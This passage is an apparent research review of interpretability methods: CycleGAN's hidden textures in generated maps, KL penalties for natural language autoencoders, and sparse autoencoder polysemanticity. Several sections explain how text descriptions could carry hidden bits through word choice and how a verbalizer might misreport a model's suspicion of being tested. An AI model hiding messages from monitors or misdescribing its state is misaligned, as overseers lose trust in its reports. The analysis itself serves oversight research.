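CycleGAN, a method for translating between two collections of pictures without matched examples, shows that neural networks do sometimes learn the wrong pairing. One network turns pictures of the first kind into the second, and another turns them back. The networks are trained to make translated pictures look like real members of the other collection and to recover the original after the round trip. This is close to the autoencoder's problem, with the translated picture as the code.

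*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves that these two demands can't determine the translation. Suppose a solution satisfies both perfectly, and some rearrangement of the first collection leaves its probabilities unchanged. Applying the rearrangement before translating and undoing it after translating back gives another perfect solution. The proof covers the divergence as well as the round-trip error, so the divergence half of the argument is a theorem for pairs of image collections.

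Such rearrangements exist whenever two separate outcomes have the same probability or part of the distribution is continuous. In the continuous case there are infinitely many, because any two stretches with equal probability can be swapped. English is similarly flexible because paraphrases divide a meaning into small pieces that can be moved separately.

Moriakov and colleagues then trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The two collections were the same, so the natural solution was to leave every picture unchanged. Instead, the networks tended to learn a permutation of the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

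This is the relabelling example carried out with real networks. Every output is a convincing digit and the second network recovers the original, but anyone who reads the intermediate picture gets the wrong number. These networks didn't start with the digits' ordinary meanings, so the experiment shows that training can settle on a wrong convention but doesn't test whether it would abandon a right one.

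For images, a partial remedy is to add a penalty for changing the picture at all. Moriakov and colleagues tested this on brain scans, where the unwanted rearrangement was a left-right flip. A heavier penalty made the flipped solution less competitive but didn't always make the translations correspondingly more accurate. The remedy also requires two collections that can be compared pixel by pixel, and text and activations can't be.

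### Photographs hidden in maps

A code can also mislead by containing information that a reader can't see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned those maps back into photographs. The maps looked realistic, and the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals.

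The rebuilt photographs were suspiciously good. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, but the rebuilt photograph had every dot in place. When Chu and colleagues boosted the map's contrast, they found a fine texture in regions that had looked empty. A real map given the same treatment had no such texture.

They tested how the second network used this texture by adding noise to the maps.

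- Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could.
- Smoother noise, which varied gradually across the map, had much less effect. The visible map is itself made of smooth regions, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine texture.
- Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

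Chu and colleagues could also make the second network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals, which in effect helped the first network hide them.

This happens because many photographs correspond to the same map. Roof colours and trees don't appear on a street map, but the round trip requires the second network to restore them. The map therefore has to carry that information, and the discriminator, which enforced realism, didn't prevent it from being encoded in the texture. A short description of an activation is under the same pressure to carry extra information, because an activation contains far more detail than a person would put in a paragraph.

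The hidden texture made the generated maps different from real ones, so a discriminator that detected it could have rejected them. On its own, the experiment shows only that a particular discriminator was weak. The permuted digits are stronger evidence against the divergence penalty itself, because even a perfect discriminator would accept them.

In text, though, a verbalizer could hide information that even a perfect discriminator would miss. If writers use "big" and "large" equally often in some context, a verbalizer can send one bit through its choice between them and still use each word half the time. Forty such independent choices could carry 40 bits without changing the distribution of messages. Rewording the message before the reconstructor reads it would remove these bits, much as JPEG removed the texture. Rewording wouldn't undo a change of meaning, because a paraphrase of "it is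 planning a rhyme" is still about a rhyme.

Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the leftover information, so that the networks would be less likely to hide it in the visible picture. An autoencoder could similarly store leftover information in a few unexplained numbers beside the text, and readers would know that they couldn't interpret those numbers.

### Comparing messages input by input

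All of these failures get past a penalty that compares one whole distribution of messages with another. But a designer can instead compare the verbalizer's message for each activation with what a reference model would write for the same activation:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(p(z|h)\,\|\,r(z|h)\big)\big]$$

If the reference r depends meaningfully on the activation, this penalty constrains meaning. Suppose that in the four-message example the reference gives the correct message a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. A verbalizer that always writes the correct message incurs a penalty of 0.04 bits, while one that uses the shifted messages incurs 6.64 bits every time, so relabelling now increases the penalty.

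The same penalty also discourages hidden signals. If the reference would choose "big" or "large" with equal probability for a given activation, a verbalizer that always chooses "big" for it incurs a penalty of one bit. The verbalizer can still send the hidden bit if the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

This is the best answer to the relabelling argument, and it is a good one, but it depends on what the reference knows. Consider a reference that writes fluent English without any knowledge of the activation, so that r(z|h) is simply r(z). The penalty then splits into two parts:

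$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(p(z|h)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big] = I(H;Z) + D_{KL}(p_Z\,\|\,r)$$

The first part penalizes every bit that the text carries about the activation, whether true or misleading. The second is the overall divergence. Neither depends on which message goes with which activation, so in the four-message example the ordinary and shifted verbalizers both incur a penalty of exactly two bits.

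So comparing input by input protects meaning only if the reference can interpret the activation. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes an independently developed autoencoder of the same kind, which uses a KL penalty against the base model to keep outputs coherent. Whether such a penalty also protects meaning depends on how well the base model can interpret the activation it receives.

A verbalizer that has learned from ordinary summaries is a more informative reference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write the summaries from passages of text, instructing it to imagine what a language model reading each passage would be "thinking about". A reference trained on these summaries should connect activations with the right topics, which would rule out wholesale relabelling. But Claude was given only the passages and not the activations, so its summaries are guesses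 about the model's internal state. They are likely to be least accurate where the text doesn't reveal that state.

An overseer cares most about cases where the reference gives the true message a low probability. Suppose a model suspects a test while reading an apparently ordinary question, and the reference gives "this is an ordinary question" a probability of 97% and "it suspects a test" 1%. A verbalizer then incurs a penalty of 6.64 bits for reporting the suspicion and 0.04 bits for the false message. Training can still favor the true message if it improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

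### How much correct information is enough?

A reference can be useful without being right about every activation. Research on translating between image collections suggests that a little reliable information can rule out many wrong pairings.

One approach is to match distributions within groups. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) cites a proof that two groups can be enough under suitable conditions. In the four-message example, suppose the activations come from two equally large sets of transcripts. The four kinds of message make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the first set, and the order is reversed in the second. Each kind still makes up 25% overall, so a penalty on the overall distribution rules out none of the 24 pairings, but only the correct pairing gives the right proportions in both sets.

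Paraphrases don't reopen the loophole here. Messages about a test should be four times as common in the first set as in the second. No other kind of activation has a ratio that high, so no mixture of the other kinds could produce those messages in the right proportions. The argument fails if the activations also reveal which set they came from, because the verbalizer could then use a different private convention in each. Real activations might well reveal this, for instance if one set were computer code. The designer also needs to know the correct proportions in each set.

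Another approach uses a few matched pairs. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that matching overall distributions and fixing one correct pair can determine the whole translation. It also finds that in practice, up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for 128-by-128-pixel images.

A single pair is enough only because the theorem also requires each input feature to affect a limited set of output features, in a pattern that lets the features be told apart. Training must also search for the translation with the fewest such connections. Without that structure, one correct pair in the four-message example still leaves six possible pairings, and it takes three correct pairs to identify the right one. The theorem also assumes a smooth, reversible translation between continuous spaces, so it doesn't apply directly to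 sentences.

For text, it is hard to find activations whose correct descriptions are known. Researchers can create some by putting an instruction in the prompt, then train a model to answer questions about the resulting activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that methods of this kind work only where researchers can establish what an activation encodes, so the training data are narrow and the model has to generalise to everything else. A verbalizer might correctly describe a secret instruction in a prompt but misdescribe a suspicion that researchers did not put there.

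## Sparse autoencoders and the cost of single-concept features

A sparse autoencoder's code can mislead a reader if one feature mixes several concepts. Mencattini and colleagues treat this mixing as a third quantity beside rate and distortion, which makes their work the most direct use of rate-distortion-perception theory in interpretability. They show that limiting features to single concepts requires a higher rate or more distortion, by an amount that depends on which concepts occur together in the data. But their third quantity isn't a distance between distributions, so the result gives little support to penalties based on such distances.

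### Counting features and counting bits

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a code z, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most entries to zero. Each remaining entry is an active feature. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed vector called the bias. Training minimises

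$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)\big]$$

where S penalises codes that aren't sparse and λ is the weight of that penalty. A common variant called TopK needs no penalty because it keeps only the K largest entries. Neuroscientists and engineers had used similar codes for decades, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but their algorithms usually searched for the best code for each input separately, which is too slow for modern language models.

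Mencattini and colleagues use squared error as the distortion and the average number of active features as the rate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead uses the sum of the features' strengths as the rate, and neither rate is measured in bits.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone who has the decoder. The sender specifies which features are active and how strong each one is. With L active features from a dictionary of M, and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about L(B + log₂ M) bits. A dictionary of 25,000 features trained on GPT-2, a small language model, with 65 active at a time and 7 bits per strength, needs about 1,405 bits per activation. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

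At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, the word fragments the model reads. Only one feature would be active for each text, but describing it would take about 2,000 bits by Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula. (The paper prints 13,993, the result of multiplying B by log₂ M instead of adding them.) So the sparsest code isn't the shortest. When they compared autoencoders with equal error on handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser codes used features close to whole digits, and denser ones used small fragments.

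Counting features also favours merging more than counting bits does. Suppose two concepts each occur 10% of the time and each has its own feature, so 0.2 features are active on average. We could add a third feature that fires when both concepts occur, and let the original two fire only when their concept occurs alone. This always lowers the average number of active features, but it lowers the number of bits only if the concepts occur together often enough. If they are independent, the description grows from 0.938 bits to 0.954 bits. If they occur together 8% of the time, it shrinks to 0.685 bits.

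A short description isn't necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each feature without considering the others. They cite Blau and Michaeli's rate-distortion-perception theory and suggest that someone could work out a formal link to it.

Researchers still use description length to compare different kinds of dictionaries. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that, for one vision model, features grouped in small blocks describe activations in fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at the same error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the more basic objection that we ultimately want short descriptions of a network's computations, which a short description of its activations might not provide.

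### A measure of mixing

Mencattini and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of true concept directions. They compare each feature's direction $\hat{v}_i$ with the concept direction $v_\ell$ that it matches best:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

Here m is the number of features. A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the sum. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts contributes ½, and an equal mixture of four contributes ¾. The measure doesn't penalize missing concepts or duplicate features, so a dictionary whose features all point along the same concept gets a perfect score.

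The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate of any dictionary that meets a limit on error and a limit on P. Loosening either limit never raises this rate, but the same would be true of any added constraint. Mencattini and colleagues therefore make stronger assumptions to find out whether separating concepts actually requires a higher rate or more error. They assume that concepts are perpendicular and either fully present or absent, that the autoencoder has no biases, and that each feature is a plain sum of concepts.

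A monosemantic dictionary then has two options for each concept present in an activation. It can use one active feature to represent the concept, or it can leave the concept out and add exactly 1 to the squared error. As long as it never outputs a concept that is absent,

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}]$$

Reducing error by one unit therefore takes exactly one unit of rate. A merged feature can reduce error more for the same rate because it can account for two concepts at once.

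### Three concepts and two features

Suppose the concepts are "bird" (i), "animal" (j) and "question" (k), and the dictionary has two features that can both be active at once.

| Concepts present | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bird and animal | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.05 |
| Animal only | 0.10 |
| Animal and question | 0.05 |
| Question only | 0.40 |

The best monosemantic pair is "animal" and "question". It omits "bird", which is present 45% of the time, so its error is 0.45. If we replace "animal" with a merged feature that outputs "bird" and "animal" together whenever both are present, the only mistakes are on the 15% of activations with an animal that isn't a bird. The error falls to 0.15, and the average number of active features falls from 1.10 to 0.95.

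Mencattini and colleagues derive the general condition for this replacement to reduce the error:

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

The left side of the condition is how often the two concepts occur together, here 0.45, and the right side is how often "animal" occurs without "bird", here 0.15. The condition compares the merged dictionary only with the pair "animal" and "question", which isn't always the best monosemantic pair. If the 40% of activations with only a question contained no concept, the pair "bird" and "animal" would have an error of 0.10 and do better than the merged dictionary. Merging helps here because a third common concept needs space in the dictionary.

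With room for a third feature, a monosemantic dictionary can reconstruct everything, but it needs 1.55 active features on average. A dictionary with "bird and animal", "animal without bird" and "question" also reconstructs everything and needs only 1.10. The difference of 0.45 is an example of what Mencattini and colleagues call the rate tax. Their theorem takes the lowest error that any dictionary can reach at rate k, and assumes that no monosemantic dictionary reaches it at that rate. A monosemantic dictionary that does as well then needs

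$$R \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}] - \delta > k$$

where δ is the largest error that a monosemantic dictionary can have without doing worse. In the example, δ is 0 and k is 1.10. The tax is smaller if we count bits in the way Ayonrinde and colleagues do, with 2.96 bits for the monosemantic dictionary and 2.60 for the other.

For images, posterior sampling achieves perfect realism while at most doubling the squared error. The increase in error from requiring monosemanticity has no such limit. In the example with two features, the requirement triples the error from 0.15 to 0.45. If every animal were a bird, the merged dictionary would have no error, but the best monosemantic pair would still have some.

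A feature can also be polysemantic by this measure and still be legible. A person who looked at examples of the merged feature would probably label it "bird" and be right every time it fired. But someone who searches the two-feature dictionary for "animal" will have trouble, because no feature in it fires for a dog.

### Co-occurrence or correlation

Mencattini and colleagues argue that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for this. Two common concepts can often occur together by chance, even if they are uncorrelated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had earlier attributed merging to correlation in *Feature Hedging*.

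Much of the disagreement comes from the assumption that the autoencoder has no bias. Suppose a feature fires exactly when concept f₁ is present. With a bias, the decoder can output the average activation for cases without f₁ when the feature is off, and the average for cases with f₁ when it is on. The feature's direction only has to supply the difference between those averages:

$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2\,|\,f_1) - P(f_2\,|\,\text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

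If the concepts are independent, the bracket is zero and the feature is pure. Without a bias, the second probability drops out of the formula, so f₂ gets mixed in even if it occurs with f₁ only by chance.

Toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues fit this calculation. They trained a one-feature autoencoder with a bias on two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature matched f₁ and the bias contained f₂ at a strength equal to f₂'s probability, 0.2. When f₂ occurred only alongside f₁, the feature included some of f₂. When f₂ was less common alongside f₁ than without it, the feature included a negative amount of f₂, which co-occurrence alone can't explain. Practical autoencoders usually have biases, so correlation probably predicts how their features mix concepts better than co-occurrence does.

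Chanin and colleagues also looked for merging in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, then added 64 new features to each and continued training, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old features had contained parts of concepts that the new ones now covered, they should have changed along the new features' directions. At every dictionary size, the old features changed more along those directions than along random ones, and the effect was much larger in small dictionaries. In one case, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older feature for "rel", an HTML attribute used when linking to style sheets.

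Making the dictionary wider reduces this kind of merging but makes another distortion more likely: feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific one fires. In the three-feature dictionary above, for example, the "animal" feature never fires when a bird is present.

### How much of the problem is in the data?

Mencattini and colleagues tested the tradeoff on artificial activations made from 20 concepts in six dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders with one to eight active features, a range of penalties on polysemanticity and seven random seeds. Features that mixed fewer concepts came with more reconstruction error at a given limit on active features, and with more active features at a given limit on error.

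Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the tradeoff also appears outside the theory's assumptions. But the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. Only about 0.6 concepts were active per sample on average, so some of the mixing may have come from fitting twenty concepts into six dimensions.

In a smaller run, a dictionary that began close to the true concepts rotated away from them during training as its error fell. Starting close to the true concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that features will stay legible. Natural language autoencoders may be more stable, because their two models would have to change a message's meaning together, whereas a feature can rotate a little at a time.

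Mencattini and colleagues conclude from the toy model that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the architecture or the optimiser. Even with new training data, single-concept features would still raise rate or distortion on the original activations. If we trained the three-feature dictionary on data where birds and animals rarely appeared together, it might learn three single-concept features, but it would still need an average of 1.55 features for each activation in the table.

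The choice of architecture can also matter greatly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 concepts that were equally common and occurred independently, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the concepts. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three concepts. Since TopK succeeded on the same data, the data did not make these failures unavoidable.

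When the concepts varied in frequency, as they do in practice, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing reconstruction quality would not show which dictionary had recovered more concepts.

Designers can also accept slightly worse reconstruction in exchange for features closer to single concepts. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that the Matryoshka design reconstructs activations slightly less well than some others but separates concepts much better. This design requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, which encourages general features in that part.

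### Can the tradeoff test interpretability metrics?

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers use substitutes for P. Mencattini and colleagues audited nine of them, using existing SAEBench scores for autoencoders trained on Gemma. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder had fewer active features and no more error than the other, or less error and no more active features. They reasoned that this more economical autoencoder should be at least as polysemantic as the other. The violation rate is the share of these pairs that a metric ranks the other way, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is chance. The rank correlation measures whether polysemanticity falls across all the autoencoders as rate and error rise, and its ideal value is +1.

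| Metric | What it tests | Violation rate, TopK | Rank correlation, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU | Rank correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a language model's description of a feature predicts where it fires | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes only the chosen knowledge | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Disentanglement | Whether edits change one fact and leave related facts alone | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
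| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier using an unwanted cue | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a few features harms only the intended classifier | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| Isolation | Whether edits leave related facts alone | 0.52 | +0.11 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature fails on specific cases | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
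| Splitting | Whether one concept is spread over several features | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse Probing | Whether a few features identify a known concept | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

On TopK, only Splitting and Sparse Probing lean clearly in the predicted direction on both tests, though only weakly. On ReLU, an older design that uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, eight of the nine metrics do worse than chance. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that AutoInterp, the most expensive metric, is the most misaligned with the tradeoff.

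That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns the best dictionary possible within given limits and implies nothing about any two trained dictionaries. If one has more active features and more error than the other, that might be the result of keeping concepts separate, or it might just be a worse dictionary.

In the bird example, a bad dictionary could have one feature for "bird" and another that outputs "animal and question" whenever either is present. This dictionary has 1.45 active features on average, an error of 0.90 and a polysemanticity of 0.25. The monosemantic pair "animal" and "question" is better on all three measures. The audit would record this as a violation even if it used the true P.

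Something similar could explain AutoInterp's result. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better and score higher on AutoInterp, and that sparser codes often have more interpretable features. If the audit compares dictionaries of different sizes, these patterns would produce many violations whether or not AutoInterp tracks polysemanticity.

Comparing only the best dictionaries wouldn't fix the test. If we took the lowest polysemanticity score among the trained dictionaries that meet each pair of limits, loosening the limits could never raise that score, because it only adds dictionaries to choose from. Even a metric that assigned random numbers would therefore pass the test.

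Testing the benchmarks on data with known features is more informative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. On concepts built from features that the dictionaries had room to learn, Sparse Probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely each dictionary matched the true features. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't test AutoInterp this way because it needs real text.

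Korznikov and colleagues give a better reason to distrust AutoInterp. They trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some components at or near their random starting values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on AutoInterp and 0.69 against 0.72 on Sparse Probing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in a vision model, one monosemanticity score averaged over the dictionary barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or random activations. So the audit's criticism of current metrics is reasonable, although its own test doesn't establish it.

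### Why this doesn't support a distance penalty

The polysemanticity measure uses a list of true concepts to compare with each feature, but a penalty on the distance between distributions does not. The bird example shows how much this matters.

One dictionary might have the features "bird" and "question", and another "bird and animal" and "question". Every bird in the example is an animal, so the features of both dictionaries fire on the same activations. Their codes are the same for every input and therefore have identical distributions. The dictionaries differ only in what the decoder adds when the first feature fires, yet the first dictionary has a polysemanticity of 0 and the second has 0.25.

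A realism penalty on the reconstructed activations would favour the merged feature over single-concept features. The total variation distance between the original and reconstructed activations is 0.15 for the merged dictionary, compared with 0.60 for "bird" and "question" and 0.45 for "animal" and "question", the most accurate monosemantic pair. Realistic reconstructions preserve which concepts occur together, and with only two features, merging is the best way to do this.

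## Training runs with text as the code

Natural language autoencoders are the closest thing to a direct test of a distance penalty, because their training applies one to the text that people read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions stayed in recognisable English while reconstruction improved a great deal, but the writing got worse, and many specific claims were false throughout training.

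### One step of training

The researchers run a passage through the model under study and record the activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They rescale it to length 1. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. The verbalizer, a full copy of the model, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One position in the prompt holds the activation where a word would normally go.
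2. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets, fewer than 500 tokens in all. It picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns.
3. The reconstructor reads the text. It is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with a learned map that turns its last activation into a guess at the original.
4. The squared distance between the guess and the original is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression.
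5. The verbalizer can't learn that way, because no gradient passes back through a random choice of words. It learns by reinforcement learning instead: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower error more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the mean activation.

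### Starting from summaries

A fresh copy of the model has not been trained to take an activation as input in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, training the verbalizer to produce a summary from an activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

The prompt for these summaries instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to give the features that would matter most for predicting the next words, with quotations where relevant, and to describe the end of the passage in the last feature. One passage about Korean court politics breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude described the formal chronicle style and predicted that the rest of the title must come next.

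After the warm start, the autoencoders explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. The style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### What the penalty compares

During reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward:

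$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big(AV_{\phi}\,\|\,AV_{\phi_{\text{init}}}\big)$$

The divergence, weighted by β, has the current verbalizer as its first term and the verbalizer at the start of reinforcement learning as its second. The reference is therefore a model that has already learned to describe activations, rather than a sample of ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also describes the penalty as a comparison of next-token probabilities with those after the warm start.

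Does the penalty compare the two verbalizers on the same activation, or only their overall output? The formula doesn't mention the activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define the verbalizer as a distribution over texts given an activation, and the usual form of this penalty works input by input. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives the standard reward for training language models this way:

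$$R(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_b(y|x)}$$

Here x is the input, y is the text, π_θ is the model in training, π_b is the reference and τ is the weight. The logarithm, averaged over the model's own texts, is the KL divergence for that one input. In an autoencoder, x includes the activation, so both verbalizers almost certainly describe the same activation.

The penalty should therefore discourage wholesale relabelling, but it also protects any mistakes that the verbalizer learned from Claude's guesses.

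How strong is the protection? If the reconstructor stays fixed, the verbalizer with the best total of reward and penalty is

$$p^*(z|h) \propto r(z|h)\; e^{R(h,z)/\beta}$$

where r is the reference. Suppose again that the model suspects a test, and the reference gives "this is an ordinary question" a probability of 97% and "it suspects a test" 1%. The true message overtakes the false one once its reward is higher by β ln 97, or about 4.6β.

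In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set β to 0.01 when they trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the gap has to exceed 0.046. They also normalise the rewards among descriptions of the same activation, which usually means dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. If so, a message's reward would need to exceed its rival's by only about a twentieth of that standard deviation.

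The calculation is only a rough guide, because real training stops well short of this optimum and the spread of rewards changes during training. It suggests that with a weight of 0.01, reconstruction can outweigh the reference fairly easily. That helps true messages to which the reference assigns low probability, but it helps false or garbled ones just as much if the reconstructor can use them.

Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles (Chalnev) uses a different reference. Its penalty compares the text with what the original language model would write when given neither the instructions nor the activation. Because this reference does not depend on the activation, the penalty does not protect against relabelling.

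Chalnev's warm start was different too, using about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens, followed by 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The descriptions often got the situation right but not the details. For a passage in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. On 50 sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer, although a simple classifier could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time.

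### Better reconstruction, worse writing

Reinforcement learning raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 in the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The gain was roughly linear in the logarithm of training steps, so each further improvement of the same size took much longer than the last.

Runs on open models show similar gains. For Gemma-3-27B, the fraction rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B described in kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* belongs to a pair that reaches 0.752. For an independent run that also used a penalty weight of 0.01, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps, with about half of the gain in the first ten.

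These figures can't be used to rank the autoencoders, because each is divided by the variance of a different model's activations. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained less variance than the two Haiku ones throughout training, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether its text revealed known facts, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five tests rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small. The Opus autoencoder's text classification score, for example, rose from 83% to 86%.

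Meanwhile the writing got steadily worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they never reward good writing directly. They credit the KL penalty with preserving fluency, so it apparently slowed the decline without stopping it.

Part of the decline may come from how they scored reconstruction. They rewarded the verbalizer with the negative logarithm of the error, which they had chosen in early experiments because a few activations were far larger than the rest. They kept the logarithm even after rescaling every activation to length 1 removed that problem. When they informally tried dropping it, training was slower and some test scores fell slightly, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same fraction of variance explained.

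A possible reason is that the logarithm gives the verbalizer more reward for the same cut in error as the error shrinks. Cutting the error from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 0.15 to the reward, while cutting it from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 0.29. Without the logarithm, both cuts add 0.1. The penalty's weight stays the same, so the penalty would matter less and less in the later stages. This explanation fails if training rescales the rewards within each group of descriptions, because that would cancel most of the difference.

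Whatever the reason, some of the lost quality was avoidable. A theorem about the best possible tradeoff between reconstruction and readability would explain little about these runs, because a small change to the reward improved one without reducing the other.

### Do the words keep their ordinary meaning?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden signals by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French only slightly reduced the fraction of variance explained, and this reduction didn't grow during training. The reconstructor therefore gets most of its information from the text's meaning, and little from its exact wording or order.

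Two other rewrites caused much larger losses: condensing the description to two or three sentences, and removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. The loss from removing contradictions may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both rewrites to hurt reconstruction because they remove information.

That is a fair defence, but the contradictions need a closer look. If a description says that a passage comes from both a novel and a news report, at least one claim is false. If the reconstructor does worse without the contradiction, it is getting information from it that a literal reader would not. It might be treating the pair as a sign of uncertainty, which a careful reader could also learn to do, or the pair might have acquired a meaning of its own.

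Editing the text gives better evidence about meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

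So the reconstructor decoded "mouse" roughly as a reader would. The edit worked only about half the time, though, and sometimes produced odd lines. A test on one rhyme also doesn't rule out private conventions elsewhere, and Denamganaï found signs of such conventions in one of two released autoencoders.

The penalty also depends on the warm start. A penalty against the starting verbalizer wouldn't have helped much in the early runs that had no warm start and turned to garbled text, because it would have kept the verbalizer close to the nonsense an untrained copy writes.

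The warm start also affects whether the text is believable. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which another team warm-started an autoencoder on implausible claims instead of sensible summaries. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. The text was readable in both cases, but training for reconstruction did almost nothing to correct the bad start.

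### Where the false claims are

To find out which claims are false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder into separate claims and judge each against the passage the model was reading. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, but the researchers considered it generally reliable.

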